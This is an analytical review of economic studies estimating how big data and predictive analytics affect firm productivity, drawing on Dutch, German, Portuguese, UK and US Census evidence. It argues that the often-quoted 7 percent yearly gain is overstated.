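Müller's explanation for the pattern is plausible. IT-intensive companies already have systems that can feed data to the software and employees who know how to use it, and both make analytics more valuable. Müller thinks companies in competitive industries, where many sell similar products, are probably better at exploiting the software.

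The competition result has some independent support. *Profiting from big data analytics* (Raguseo, Vitari and Pigni, 2020) surveyed medium-sized and large French companies about whether they used any of eight kinds of analytics tool and how many years ago they had started. It matched the answers from 176 companies to their accounts for 2004 to 2016. The share using such tools rose from about 8 to 36 percent over the period. The study used firm fixed effects, but it measured profitability (return on sales, assets and equity) rather than productivity. A company can become more productive without earning more, for instance if competition forces it to pass the savings on to customers.

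The direct coefficient on analytics was not distinguishable from zero at the 5 percent level in any of the nine regressions. Roughly speaking, analytics had no clear link with profit in a company of average size in an industry of average concentration. The link was stronger in larger companies and in industries where sales were spread over many competitors, which fits what Müller and colleagues found. But the French sample contains very few companies in concentrated industries. The reported shares of analytics users among them (14.3, 28.5 and 37.5 percent in different years) are consistent with a group of only seven or eight companies. The regressions therefore mainly compare fairly competitive industries with one another.

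Raguseo and colleagues also checked whether profitable companies were more likely to adopt analytics the following year. They found that they were not, and concluded that reverse causality and similar biases were "not a concern". That conclusion is too strong, because the check would not detect the bias that arises when a capable new manager buys analytics and improves the rest of the business at the same time, which they had described a page earlier.

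### From an association to a yearly gain

Müller and others stated the result more strongly when they repeated it. In ITU's press release, Müller put the gain in IT-intensive industries at almost 7 percent "on average per year" compared with similar companies without such systems. This most likely means that users were almost 7 percent ahead in any given year, not that their lead grew by that much every year.

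The Swedish review's summary replaced the ambiguous phrase with a firm claim that studies based on objective data have identified a causal link between investment in big data analytics and yearly productivity gains of 3 to 7 percent in certain industries. The summary doesn't name the studies, but the range and the lack of any significant effect in uncompetitive industries match Müller and colleagues. Their abstract reports an association rather than a causal link, and doesn't call the gain yearly.

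## Official business surveys in the Netherlands and Germany

Statistical offices across the EU run a common survey of how businesses use computers and the internet, and several rounds between 2016 and 2020 included questions about big data. Andres and colleagues linked the Dutch and German answers to official figures on each firm's value added, staff and investment. The linked data contain 25,122 Dutch and 8,612 German observations, each covering one firm in one year. Most come from small and medium-sized firms, which the two studies behind the 7 percent figure largely left out.

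The survey lists four kinds of big data: readings from the firm's own sensors or smart devices, location data from portable devices, social media data, and anything else. A firm counts as a user if it analysed at least one of them in the previous year, even if an outside contractor did the work. The survey doesn't measure how much analysis a firm does or cover what it does with the results. By this definition, 32 percent of the Dutch observations and 22 percent of the German ones are users. Larger firms are more likely to use big data. In the Netherlands in 2020, 56 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used it, compared with 26 percent of those with fewer than 50.

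### How the estimate shrinks

Andres and colleagues estimated a production function with value added per worker as the outcome. They began with labour, capital and a yes-or-no variable for big data use, then added controls in three steps. The table gives the coefficient on big data use at each step.

| Controls in the equation | Netherlands | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Labour and capital only | 0.081 | 0.059 |
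| Year added | 0.086 | 0.071 |
| Industry added | 0.048 | 0.074 |
| General digitalisation added | 0.014 | 0.024 |

The Dutch productivity gap between users and non-users is about 8.1 percent in the first estimate, 4.8 percent among firms in the same industry, and 1.4 percent in the final estimate. The German gap rises from 5.9 to 7.4 percent, then falls to 2.4 percent. The earlier estimates are all clearly positive, but the two final ones are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

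The drop at the industry step means that Dutch users cluster in industries where value added per worker is high anyway. The German results show no such drop, perhaps because the sample leaves out shops, hotels and construction firms.

The last control does most of the work. It is the share of employees who use a device with internet access in their daily work. Among Dutch users of big data this share averages 76 percent, compared with 67 percent among non-users. In Germany the averages are 69 and 55 percent. Firms with a higher share are also more productive, so an equation without this control credits big data with some of that difference. The size of the error follows a simple rule:

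estimate without the control = estimate with it + γ × g

Here γ is the productivity difference that goes with one more percentage point of connected employees, and g is the gap in that share between users and non-users that are alike in the other controls. The Dutch γ is 0.0048. The estimate fell from 0.0477 to 0.0143, a drop of 0.0334, so g must be about 7 points:

0.0143 + 0.0048 × 7 ≈ 0.048

The same calculation for Germany, where γ is 0.0058, gives a gap of 8 to 9 points. In both countries, a modest difference in how many employees work online accounts for about two thirds of the apparent benefit of big data.

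### Ruling out 7 percent

The 95 percent confidence intervals for the final Dutch estimate and the German estimate both exclude a gain of 7 percent, which corresponds to a coefficient of 0.068. The Dutch estimate has a standard error of 0.009, and its interval runs from −0.003 to 0.032, or from about −0.3 to 3.2 percent. The German estimate has a standard error of 0.020, and its interval runs from about −1.5 to 6.5 percent.

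The Dutch result is much safer than the German one. Many firms appear in several years, and repeated observations of one firm carry less information than the same number of separate firms. The notes to the regression tables don't mention any adjustment for this. If none was made, the correct standard errors could be up to twice as large in the Netherlands, where a firm can appear four times, and up to about 1.7 times as large in Germany, where it can appear three times. These limits are the square roots of 4 and 3, and they apply if a firm's observations are all alike. Doubling the Dutch standard error raises the top of the interval only to about 5 percent. In Germany, a 12 percent increase in the standard error would be enough to bring 7 percent inside the interval.

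The outcome is value added, so a 7 percent gain in sales from the same purchases would be even further outside the Dutch interval.

### Controlling for too much

These intervals are only as good as the digitalisation control, and there are arguments on both sides of it.

Firms where most people work at a screen differ from other firms in many ways unrelated to big data, which is the argument for controlling for the share of employees with a connected device. This control probably reflects who works at the firm, since an engineer or consultant usually produces more value added than a packer or cleaner. In the Dutch estimate, 10 more employees in every 100 with a connected device go with almost 5 percent higher productivity, which is surely too large a difference to come from the devices alone. Leaving the control out would attribute the output of a better-paid workforce to big data.

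The argument against controlling for the share of connected employees is that analytics may itself put more employees online. Suppose a delivery company starts analysing location data and gives some of its drivers tablets that show the best route. The share of connected employees rises from 40 to 45 percent, and productivity rises by 4 percent, all because of the new routes. The regression now compares this company with others where 45 percent of employees are connected. It attributes 5 × 0.48 = 2.4 percent to general digitalisation and leaves only 1.6 of the 4 percent for big data. Economists call such a control a bad control, because it is partly a result of the thing under study.

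The yes-or-no measure of big data use is also noisy. A control closely related to actual data use removes some of the real differences between firms but not the noise, so the estimate moves further toward zero.

Andres and colleagues favour the first argument and conclude that the earlier estimates mainly captured general digitalisation. The regressions can't settle how much of the difference in digitalisation existed before firms adopted analytics. The better Dutch estimate is 1.4 percent if all of the difference came first, and 4.8 percent if analytics caused all of it. The interval around 4.8 percent runs from about 3.1 to 6.7 percent, so the Dutch data narrowly count against an average gain of 7 percent even on the more generous assumption. The German interval without the digitalisation control runs from 3.3 to about 12 percent, which is consistent with a 7 percent gain. Neither version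 of the equation controls for management, so all of these estimates could be too high.

### Heavier users and larger firms

To check whether the low average for all users hid a large gain for a few, Andres and colleagues counted how many of the four kinds of data each firm analysed, while keeping the digitalisation control. Dutch firms that analysed one or two kinds were no more productive than non-users. The coefficient was 0.053 for firms that analysed three kinds. For firms that analysed all four, it was 0.098, or about 10 percent, with an interval from roughly 4 to 16 percent.

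This is the best evidence in the study for a gain as large as 7 percent, but it applies to very few firms. Only 2.5 percent of the Dutch observations, about 630, involve all four kinds of data. In Germany the figure is 0.8 percent, or about 70 observations, and the estimate of 0.111 is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The number of sources is also only a rough measure of how intensively a firm uses data. A haulier that runs its whole business on location data is counted as using fewer sources than a firm that makes slight use of all four. Firms that analyse all four kinds may also be unusually well run, so the estimated gain may partly reflect selection.

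Andres and colleagues also built a standardised score from the four answers. A score one standard deviation higher is associated with 1.3 percent higher productivity in the Netherlands and 1.6 percent in Germany. Both results are statistically significant but far below the 5 to 6 percent per standard deviation in the US survey. The two scores measure different things, however, since the US score concerned how managers make decisions.

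The kind of data seems to matter too. Using the firm's own sensor data is associated with about 3 percent higher productivity in the Netherlands and 8 percent in Germany. The estimates for location data and social media data are close to zero or too imprecise to interpret. The largest coefficients, 0.056 in the Netherlands and 0.114 in Germany, are for the category "other", so it is unclear what data these firms were analysing.

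Large Dutch firms show productivity gains from big data, but the estimated gain depends on the method. A regression on all firms that lets only the effect of big data vary with firm size gives large firms a coefficient of 0.082. A separate regression on large firms alone gives 0.043, with an interval from about 1 to 8 percent. The second figure is probably better, because the relation between digitalisation and productivity is twice as steep in large firms as in small ones, and the first regression does not allow for this difference. Under both estimates, 7 percent remains possible for large Dutch firms, which are the most similar to the firms in the American and vendor studies. For large German firms, the separate estimate is 0.030 and not statistically significant.

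Some of the other differences, between years and between firm sizes, look like noise. The Dutch estimate rises from −0.9 percent in 2016 to 3.7 percent in 2020, which Andres and colleagues attribute to the time a new technology takes to spread. But the German estimate falls over the same years, from 5.5 percent to about zero. Small German firms with at least three kinds of data appear to be about 21 percent less productive than other small firms, while large firms with that many appear to be about 19 percent more productive than other large firms. Only 2.6 percent of the German observations are of firms with at least three kinds of data, so a few unusual firms could produce differences this large.

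Evidence from Portugal gives some support to the pattern by size. In *Big Data Analytics, Firm Size, and Performance*, Conti, Godinho de Matos and Valentini (2024) found that large firms gained mainly in value added and small firms mainly in sales. They attribute this to large firms using the analysis to improve processes and cut costs, while small firms use it to develop new products. The distinction matters for productivity because extra sales add no value if purchases rise by the same amount.

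### Following the same firms over time

When Andres and colleagues added firm fixed effects, the results were mostly insignificant for the Netherlands and always insignificant for Germany. They give no figures for these regressions, so readers can't tell whether the estimates were close to zero or just imprecise. They draw no firm conclusion because the panel is short and many firms appear in it only occasionally. The questions in later rounds of the survey shifted from big data to AI, which makes the panel hard to extend.

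Sam Hainsworth's British working paper, *Does Artificial Intelligence benefit UK businesses?*, found no effect with firm fixed effects, but its data are too weak to answer this question. The paper uses the UK's version of the business survey and keeps only the 457 firms present in all five years from 2015 to 2019. The outcome is turnover per employee, with no data on capital or purchases. The coefficient on big data use is −0.01 with a standard error of 0.02, so the interval runs from about −5 to 3 percent and appears to exclude 7 percent.

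The problem is that the survey asked about big data only in 2015 and 2019. Hainsworth filled gaps by carrying a firm's last answer forward. Suppose a firm starts using big data in January 2016 and is 6 percent more productive from then on. The dataset still records it as a non-user until 2019:

| Year | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True gain (percent) | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
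| Recorded as a user | no | no | no | no | yes |

The firm's average gain in the four "non-user" years is 4.5 percent, so the estimated effect is 6 − 4.5 = 1.5 percent, a quarter of the true one. For a firm that started in 2018, the estimate would be closer but still too low. Hainsworth also describes a study by Diane Coyle and colleagues of more than 2,000 large UK firms between 2015 and 2018, which found that firms using digital technologies, including big data analytics, had higher total factor productivity. This is consistent with the Dutch result for large firms, although the UK study covers a mixture of technologies.

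In *The Impact of Digitalisation on Productivity*, an OECD working paper, Borowiecki, Pareliussen and colleagues (2021) tested whether productivity grows faster at Dutch firms that use big data. They used the Dutch survey for 2015 to 2017 and excluded the most productive 5 percent of firms in each industry and year to study what helps other firms catch up. Big data use was associated with 0.5 percentage points more productivity growth a year in an ordinary regression and 1.3 points more with an instrumental variable. The standard errors were 1.3 and 1.4 points respectively, so neither estimate differs significantly from zero. The same method found a significant effect for fast broadband.

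The instrument multiplies a firm's own big data use in the previous year by the average use among other firms in its industry. The previous year's use came from the same managers and budget as the current year's, so the instrument doesn't correct for selection.

This null result is also weaker evidence against a 7 percent gain than it seems, because growth of 1.3 points a year is not small. In the same equation, firms close about 21 percent of their gap to the industry's leaders each year. A user that pulls ahead therefore loses about 21 percent of its lead every year, because the firms behind it have more room to catch up. The lead stops growing when the yearly boost equals the yearly loss:

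0.013 = 0.214 × lead, so lead = 0.013 / 0.214 ≈ 0.06

The estimate implies that users end up about 6 percent more productive in the long run. Applying the same formula to the ends of the 95 percent interval gives a range from a loss of about 7 percent to a gain of about 20 percent. Borowiecki and colleagues therefore didn't find a statistically significant effect, but their data can't exclude the one that policymakers quote.

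### First movers in Portugal

The European estimate closest to 7 percent comes from Cerqueira, Alexandre and Portela (2023), in *Digitalization*. They linked Portugal's part of the EU survey, which asked about big data in 2016 and 2018, to company accounts and personnel records. They call firms that already used big data in 2016 first movers, although some may have started years earlier. First movers had about 6 percent higher labour productivity and 3.6 percent higher total factor productivity than firms that never reported using big data. This gap remains after controlling for the share of computer users, whereas the Dutch gap disappears after controlling for the general level of digitalisation. The comparison also differs from the Dutch one because it leaves out firms that adopted big data later.

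To make the groups more alike, Cerqueira and colleagues estimated each firm's probability of adopting from its size, its capital and whether it exported. They gave more weight to unlikely adopters and unlikely non-adopters. An adopter with an estimated probability of 10 percent counts ten times. This balances the groups on those three traits, but not on management quality.

A firm's first-mover status never changes, so ordinary fixed effects are impossible here, as they were in the US survey. Cerqueira and colleagues instead estimated each firm's permanent productivity level in a separate regression and added it as a control. This should remove some of the lasting advantage of well-run firms. But first movers keep any benefit of early adoption for the rest of the period, so the control may also remove part of that benefit, and the remaining 6 percent is hard to interpret. The standard error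 is only 0.006, but this precision doesn't strengthen the causal claim. It is smaller than the Dutch standard error, despite a sixth as many observations, probably because the added control accounts for most of the differences between firms.

Between 2015 and 2019, first movers also increased their labour productivity by about 8 percent more than firms that adopted later, and their total factor productivity by about 5 percent more. Cerqueira and colleagues see this as a reward for being early, but it could also be partly due to timing. If a new system takes up staff time before it brings benefits, a firm that adopted in 2017 or 2018 may still have been spending that time in 2019.

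Each additional year of average schooling among workers raised the labour productivity gain by about half a percentage point. By this estimate, a first mover whose workers averaged 6 years of schooling gained less than 4 percent, and one whose workers averaged 12 years gained between 6 and 7 percent.

### Start-ups that grow and fail

Almost all of these estimates describe established firms. In *Big Data-based Management Decisions and Start-up Performance* (2023, revised June 2025), Rodepeter, Gschnaidtner and Hottenrott followed 3,395 German start-ups founded between 2010 and 2015, which had about five employees on average. In 2017, about 15 percent of the founders told interviewers that they used big data analytics as a basis for management decisions. The researchers reweighted the other start-ups so that their founders matched those of the users in age, education, experience and several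 other traits.

Users were 5.2 percentage points less likely to survive their first seven years, in a sample where 91 percent of firms survived that long, and 3 percentage points more likely to file for insolvency. They also had higher operating costs, mostly because they spent more on staff. But they sold more while they were in business. Rodepeter and colleagues read the sales coefficient of 0.282 as a gain of 28 percent, but it converts to about 33 percent. Even the converted figure is approximate, because they added one euro to every sales figure before taking logarithms to keep firms without sales in the data. As a result, a start-up that goes from no sales to €1,000 counts as much as one whose sales grow a thousandfold.

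Users also had about two more employees on average, so their higher sales do not necessarily mean higher productivity. When Rodepeter and colleagues held the current number of employees constant, the coefficient on sales fell to 0.136, with an interval from −0.056 to 0.328. Users had grown larger, but this estimate does not clearly show that they sold more per worker.

Andres and colleagues, among others, cite this study as evidence that big data hurts start-ups in the short term and helps the survivors later. The data only partly support this. Founders were asked about big data once, so the data don't show when each firm began using it. Users' sales advantage did not grow significantly as the firms aged, although their advantage in staff numbers did. Only start-ups still operating in 2017 could answer, so the study misses any that adopted big data and failed before then.

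The higher failure rate also matters for the studies of established firms, which can only measure the productivity of surviving firms. If big data projects push some weaker firms out of business, the remaining users will look more productive on average even if analytics did not raise their productivity.

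## Predictive analytics in US factories

The Dutch and German estimates don't account for how well each firm is managed. The US Census Bureau collected that information for factories in 2010 and 2015 through its Management and Organizational Practices Survey. Researchers can link each plant's answers to its official figures on sales, purchases, staff and investment. The law requires plants to answer, so the sample is far larger and more representative than one drawn from a consultancy's mailing list.

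In *What Drives Differences in Management Practices?*, Bloom, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2019) found that management practices account for more than 20 percent of the variation in productivity between plants in these data, at least as much as research spending, IT or workers' education. About 40 percent of the variation in practices is between plants of the same company, so even a careful comparison of whole companies would miss much of that variation.

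### Data-driven decisions between 2005 and 2010

Brynjolfsson and McElheran (2016), in *The Rapid Adoption of Data-Driven Decision-Making*, set a demanding threshold. A plant counts as data-driven only if it meets all of these conditions:

- its answers fall in the top two of five categories both for having data to support decisions and for using them
- it tracks at least ten performance indicators, such as cost, waste or late deliveries
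- it sets both short-term and long-term production targets

A plant that tracks nine indicators counts as a non-adopter, even if its managers study them closely. Among roughly 18,000 plants with figures for both years, the share of adopters rose from 11 percent in 2005 to 30 percent in 2010. It rose from 13 to 34 percent among plants in companies with several sites, and from 5 to 15 percent among single-plant firms. Adoption was also more common in plants with more employees, more graduates and more sources of advice about management, such as consultants, suppliers and trade associations.

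The companion paper, *Data in Action* (2016), estimates the gain using plant fixed effects, which compare each plant's figures for 2005 and 2010. Value added rose by about 3 percent more at plants that crossed the threshold than at plants that stayed below it, after controls for inputs, IT and other management practices.

This is better evidence than the 2011 survey of 179 firms because it separates the effect of data from lasting differences between plants. But the gain is well below 7 percent, and it is measured against value added, so it would be an even smaller percentage of sales. The gain is also concentrated among single-plant firms, whose plants were fewer than a quarter of those below the threshold in 2005. Both studies behind the 7 percent figure covered large companies, which mostly operate several sites.

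### Answers from memory

Brynjolfsson and McElheran (2017) explain in *Data-Driven Decision Making in Action* that the Census Bureau ran the survey for 2010 and also asked respondents to describe their plant's practices five years earlier. The 2005 data on practices therefore rely on memory, while the sales and staff figures for that year come from records made at the time.

Errors in recall may have distorted the adoption figures. Among plants reported as below the threshold in 2005, those whose respondent had worked there longer than the median were about 5 percentage points less likely to meet it in 2010. Newer managers probably underestimated how much their plant used data before they arrived, and so reported a change that never happened. Brynjolfsson and McElheran suggest that experienced managers rely less on data, but that alone should produce a similar gap in a simple comparison of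 2010 practices, which requires no recollection, and the gap there is only 1 to 1.5 points.

Such false adopters would pull the 3 percent estimate toward zero, since a plant that changed nothing should see no gain. Faulty memory could also push the estimate up. A capable new manager may improve the whole plant and also remember it as less organised under the predecessor than it was, and the estimate would then include improvements that data did not cause.

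### From $918,000 to 1.5 percent

The researchers added a question about predictive analytics to the 2015 survey. It asked how often the plant relied on statistical models to forecast outcomes such as demand, production or staffing, with answers from never to daily. In *The Power of Prediction*, Brynjolfsson, Jin and McElheran (2021) analysed the answers of more than 30,000 plants for 2015 and their recollections of 2010, about 51,000 observations in total.

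Predictive analytics was used by 73 percent of plants in 2010 and 80 percent in 2015. Most used it only once a year or once a month. Machine learning was rare in US manufacturing at the time, so the results mostly concern older forecasting methods.

The abstract's figure of "up to $918,000 higher sales" is a gain of 2.87 percent for the typical plant, which sold about $32 million worth of goods a year. This estimate comes from the regression with the fewest controls. When the researchers also controlled for IT equipment, graduates, production design, management practices and data-driven decision making, the estimate halved to 1.45 percent, or $464,000. The table shows both results as exact percentages, and the estimates for more frequent use.

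| Comparison | Gain in sales (percent) | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Users and non-users, basic controls | 2.9 | 1.9 to 3.9 |
| Users and non-users, full controls | 1.5 | 0.5 to 2.4 |
| One step up in frequency, full controls | 0.9 | 0.5 to 1.3 |
| One step up in frequency, instrumental variable | 5.2 | 2.0 to 8.6 |

Neither comparison of users with non-users is compatible with an average gain of 7 percent. The same is true for value added, where the estimate with full controls is 2.3 percent and the upper end of the interval is about 4 percent. A plant that used predictive analytics daily would be four steps higher on the frequency scale than one that never used it. If each step added the same gain, the total would be about 3.6 percent, or half the 7 percent estimate.

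Some of the drop from 2.9 to 1.5 percent surely comes from removing selection effects. *Predictive Analytics And the Changing Manufacturing Employment Relationship*, a separate study of more than 25,000 plants in the Census data, found that predictive analytics was used most in professionally managed firms, younger plants, stable industries and workplaces with more educated staff. Some of the drop may also be a real benefit that the controls hide.

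The controls may not remove all selection. The control for management practices separates only the top quarter of plants from the rest, so it puts an average plant in the same category as a terrible one. Also, unlike the estimate for data-driven decisions, the 1.45 percent comes from comparing different plants. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not rely on fixed effects because too few plants changed their answer between 2010 and 2015 and late adopters tend to be the plants that expect to gain least.

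### Did the gains come after adoption?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked whether adopters were already more productive before they started using predictive analytics. They split the plants into early adopters (using it by 2010), middle adopters (starting between 2010 and 2015), and plants that had not started by 2015, and compared the groups' productivity in every year from 2010 to 2016.

Early adopters were ahead of non-adopters from the start and stayed ahead. Middle adopters were statistically indistinguishable from non-adopters until 2013, pulled clearly ahead of them in 2014, and had caught up with the early adopters by 2016, so the early adopters' larger advantage was temporary.

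The yearly comparison begins when early adopters already had the tool, so it can't show whether they were ahead before they got it. Only the middle adopters provide a real test. That group is small, because the share of users rose by only 7 percentage points, and nobody knows which year each plant started. If the starting dates were spread evenly, about three fifths of the group had the tool by the end of 2013. A true gain of 1.5 percent would then have put the group only 0.9 percent ahead on average, which could easily be too little to detect. A small lead from before adoption could also go undetected.

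The test is evidence against the idea that middle adopters were already far ahead, but it can't rule out the effect of other changes that happened at the same time.

*Data in Action* reports a similar pattern for data-driven decision making, where performance improves after adoption but not before. It finds that the productivity gap shrinks over time for both early and late adopters, so the size of the estimate depends partly on how long after adoption researchers measure it. The shrinking gap is also hard to reconcile with the claim that data raises productivity by another few percent every year.

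### Government rules as an instrument

The other evidence for causation is an instrumental variable based on data that governments require plants to collect. For example, US regulators make some paper mills, refineries and chemical plants monitor their emissions continuously, and make employers keep injury records. The rules exist to protect health and safety, but a plant that has already bought sensors and trained people to analyse the readings may be able to start forecasting at little extra cost.

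In the survey, about 25 percent of plants reported that government regulations or agencies at least partly chose what data they collected. The calculation has three steps:

1. Compare how often plants use predictive analytics. With the same controls, plants under a mandate score 0.322 higher on the frequency scale, which runs from 0 for never to 4 for daily.
2. Compare their sales. The published coefficients imply that plants under a mandate sell about 1.6 percent more from the same inputs.
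3. Divide the difference in sales by the difference in frequency: 0.0164 / 0.322 ≈ 0.051, or about 5 percent more sales for each step up in frequency.

The division assumes that the whole 1.6 percent comes from predictive analytics. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that any direct effect of regulation would be negative, because compliance takes money and attention away from production. In that case, the true gain would be larger than 5 percent.

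The researchers' own example suggests that productivity gains can come from something other than prediction. When Paul O'Neill took over the aluminium company Alcoa in the late 1980s, he made safety the priority. The company gathered data on accidents and on the maintenance and work practices behind them, developed new performance measures, reviewed them more often and linked them to managers' pay. Alcoa became safer and more productive. Better maintenance and stronger incentives can raise output without any forecasting, and in this case the chief executive, not a government, pushed for the changes.

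The researchers also used a similar instrument in their work on data-driven decision making. If mandates raise output by making managers pay more attention to data in general, then mandates are not a valid instrument for prediction alone. The 2021 regression controls for data-driven decision making only with a yes-or-no variable for plants at the top of the scale, so it would miss the improvement if a mandate moved a plant from very poor use of data to average use.

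Even a small direct effect of the mandates on sales would distort the result. Suppose mandates raise sales by 1.35 percent through better maintenance and record-keeping. That leaves 0.29 percent for predictive analytics, or 0.9 percent per step (0.29 / 0.322), the same as the ordinary estimate. If compliance instead lowers sales by 0.5 percent, the true gain is 6.6 percent per step. The researchers have only one instrument, so they can't check this result against a second estimate.

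It is also unclear what the question about mandates measures. The injury-recording rule alone covers about 1.5 million US employers, and a typical plant in the sample has around 96 employees, so far more than a quarter of these plants probably had to collect some data by law. The answers may partly reflect how well respondents know their plant's data, and well-informed respondents are probably more common in plants that use data heavily, whatever regulators require.

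The size of the estimate is another reason to doubt it. Four steps at 5 percent each compound to about 23 percent more sales for a plant that forecasts daily than for one that never does. Brynjolfsson and colleagues offer two explanations for why the instrumental estimate is almost six times the ordinary one. Noise in the frequency answers could shrink the ordinary estimate, but in the textbook case about 83 percent of the variation in those answers between otherwise similar plants would have to be error. The plants that respond to mandates could also be the ones with the most to gain, for instance because they had neglected their data until then, in which case the 5 percent would be real but apply only to them. A direct effect of the mandates explains the gap at least as well, so the ordinary estimate of 1.45 percent is the safer summary for an average plant.

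### What a complement is

Economists call two investments complements when each is worth more alongside the other. The table illustrates this with made-up average sales for four groups of plants that have the same workers, machines and materials. A value of 100 is the level for plants with neither investment.

| | No predictive analytics | Predictive analytics |
|---|---|---|
| Few graduates | 100 | 101 |
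| Many graduates | 104 | 108 |

Analytics adds 1 point where there are few graduates and 4 points where there are many. The difference between those gains, 3 points, is the complementarity:

(108 − 104) − (101 − 100) = 3

If the two investments merely added up, the bottom right cell would be 105. To estimate the extra 3 points, a researcher adds a term to the production function that equals 1 only when a plant has both:

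ln Y = c + inputs + δD + θC + κ(D × C) + u

Here C is 1 for plants with many graduates. In index points, δ is 1, θ is 4 and κ is 3. A regression that leaves out the last term can report only one gain for everyone, and that gain depends on who is in the sample. If a share s of the plants has many graduates, the average gain is:

average gain = 1 + 3s

A sample in which 20 percent of plants have many graduates would give an estimate of 1.6 points, and one in which 80 percent do would give 3.4. Two studies could therefore differ by a factor of about two even if the tool works the same way in both places.

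### Computers, graduates and steady production

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested three possible complements to predictive analytics: a stock of IT equipment that ranks in the top tenth of plants, a share of graduates in the top quarter, and a production process designed for a steady flow of similar goods. Each has a plausible link to forecasting. Computers and sensors supply the data, and educated workers can turn a forecast into a decision. A plant that makes the same product around the clock loses a lot of money when a machine stops unexpectedly, and it has far more comparable readings to learn from than a workshop that builds custom parts one at a time.

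| Possible complement | Gain from analytics with it (percent) | Gain without it (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Large stock of IT equipment | 4.1 | 0.8 |
| Many graduates | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Steady-flow production | 3.1 | 0.1 |

None of the gains in the last column is distinguishable from zero. The paper concludes that predictive analytics raises productivity only when combined with at least one of the three.

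The result for production design is the most convincing. Fewer than 0.7 percent of plants a year switched to steady-flow production, so hardly any can have changed their layout because of their analytics. This result is also the most precise, whereas the extra gain from IT equipment is significant only at the lenient 10 percent level. A gain of 7 percent remains possible only for plants with a lot of IT, where the interval runs from about 0.5 to 8 percent. For plants with many graduates or steady-flow production, the intervals end at about 5 percent.

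The "at least one" complement rule goes slightly beyond what the researchers tested. They examined each complement in a separate regression, so the plants "without" many graduates include some with plenty of computers or a steady-flow process. No published estimate covers only plants that lack all three. I infer that the gain for those plants is probably close to zero or even negative, because the gains in the last column already include some plants with another complement.

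A simpler explanation for part of the pattern is that plants with graduates and good computers may use analytics more often or more skilfully. These regressions record only whether a plant uses analytics, so a yearly sales forecast counts the same as a daily model of machine failures. Plants that use analytics more or better would therefore show larger gains, even if the same use would raise productivity just as much elsewhere.

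Adoption patterns fit that explanation quite well. A plant with all three complements was only 5.4 percentage points more likely to use analytics. The plants without them should mostly avoid analytics if it is a serious expense that brings nothing on its own. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the difference as an increase of more than 26 percent, but they measure it against the constant in their regression, 20.6 percent. Plants used analytics in 74 percent of observations, and relative to that rate the increase is about 7 percent. Many plants without the complements probably produce only a cheap annual forecast, which would explain both why they use analytics and why they gain so little from it.

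### What plants count as prediction

Before the 2015 survey went out, Census Bureau staff tested the questions on people at 14 plants around San Francisco and Boston. Pick and Brennan (2015), in *Findings and Recommendations from the Second Round of Cognitive Testing*, describe problems relevant to these estimates. Some respondents found the word "data" vague in the questions about using data and in the one about who chooses what to collect. Many of them worked in accounting and thought first of financial records rather than production.

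The single-plant firms did little or no forecasting. Some made custom products or worked in volatile industries, and others relied on gut feeling. This is hard to reconcile with the survey, in which about three quarters of plants reported using statistical forecasts. Fourteen plants, eight of them electronics makers, are too few to refute a survey of 30,000, but they suggest that some respondents counted an ordinary sales projection as predictive analytics. If so, the average gain would understate the gain from serious forecasting.

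Memory is a problem here too. A few of the people interviewed had not worked at their plant in 2010, and most of them planned to ask a colleague or make an educated guess. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that their key results held when they kept only plants whose respondent had been there since at least the year before. This check supports the 1.45 percent estimate more than the timing test, because the estimate depends mainly on differences between plants, while the timing test depends on knowing which plants started after 2010. Even long-serving respondents may misremember how often their plant used forecasts five years earlier.

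The 2010 answers also come only from plants that were still open in 2015. If analytics helped weak plants survive, the comparison leaves out that benefit and may make users look less productive, because weak plants without analytics would have closed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not study survival. They also note that plant records omit some gains elsewhere in a company, such as better administration at headquarters or inventions that other sites put into production.

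All of this evidence comes from manufacturing, where output is relatively easy to measure and machines produce much of the data. Shops, banks and hospitals may need different complements to predictive analytics, and many services resemble a custom workshop more than a paper mill because each client or patient is different. If production design matters in services as it does in factories, their average gain could be below 1.5 percent. But banks and online retailers already record nearly everything they do, which might make forecasting more valuable to them than to factories.

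## Firms that employ more data and AI specialists

The factory surveys relied partly on managers' memories and covered only manufacturing. Other economists have instead counted the people firms employ to work with data. Online profiles and résumés list a person's employers, dates and skills, so researchers can use millions of them to estimate how many data specialists a firm in any industry had each year. Because the count changes over time, they can use firm fixed effects, which a single survey doesn't allow.

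### How job histories become a measure of investment

One of the most elaborate counts comes from Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*. They combined job histories for 535 million people with 180 million job adverts. To avoid choosing a list of AI jobs by hand, they derived it from the adverts:

1. They scored each skill by how often it appears in the same adverts as machine learning, computer vision or natural language processing (software that handles human language).
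2. They gave each advert the average score of all the skills it asks for.
3. They searched the job histories for the highest-scoring skills. A person counts as an AI worker in a job if such a skill appears in its title or description, or in a patent, publication or award from that time.
4. They calculated AI workers as a share of each firm's workforce.

As a made-up example, suppose 90 percent of the adverts that list "deep learning" also list one of the three core skills, as do 4 percent of those that list "spreadsheets". An advert that lists only these two skills scores the average, (0.90 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.47.

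Job adverts show whom a firm wants to hire, but a firm that can't fill its vacancies may post many adverts and still have no specialists. Résumés show whom the firm employs. Babina and colleagues found that the two measures were highly correlated and led to similar results.

Both measures miss work that a firm buys from outside. A supermarket chain that subscribes to forecasting software may have no specialists on its payroll, so it appears to have invested nothing. This shrinks the estimated gain, just as the use of rival systems does in the vendor's records. Babina (2026) warns in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* that datasets on in-house skills and on outsourcing can lead to different conclusions. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), a review of research on AI in organisations, lists a French study in which AI use made productivity growth more volatile,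 mainly at firms that bought the technology. When the 2024 study added external AI software to its measure, the results barely changed. That is reassuring for large US companies up to 2018, but less so for later years, when renting a ready-made AI model became much easier.

*AI, Productivity, Innovation* (Acharya, Shao and Xu, 2026) uses records of the software installed at firms' sites to identify 518 firms that had adopted AI. These records capture purchases, but the paper dates adoption from the first AI product at any site, so a small trial in one office counts as much as a system used across the company.

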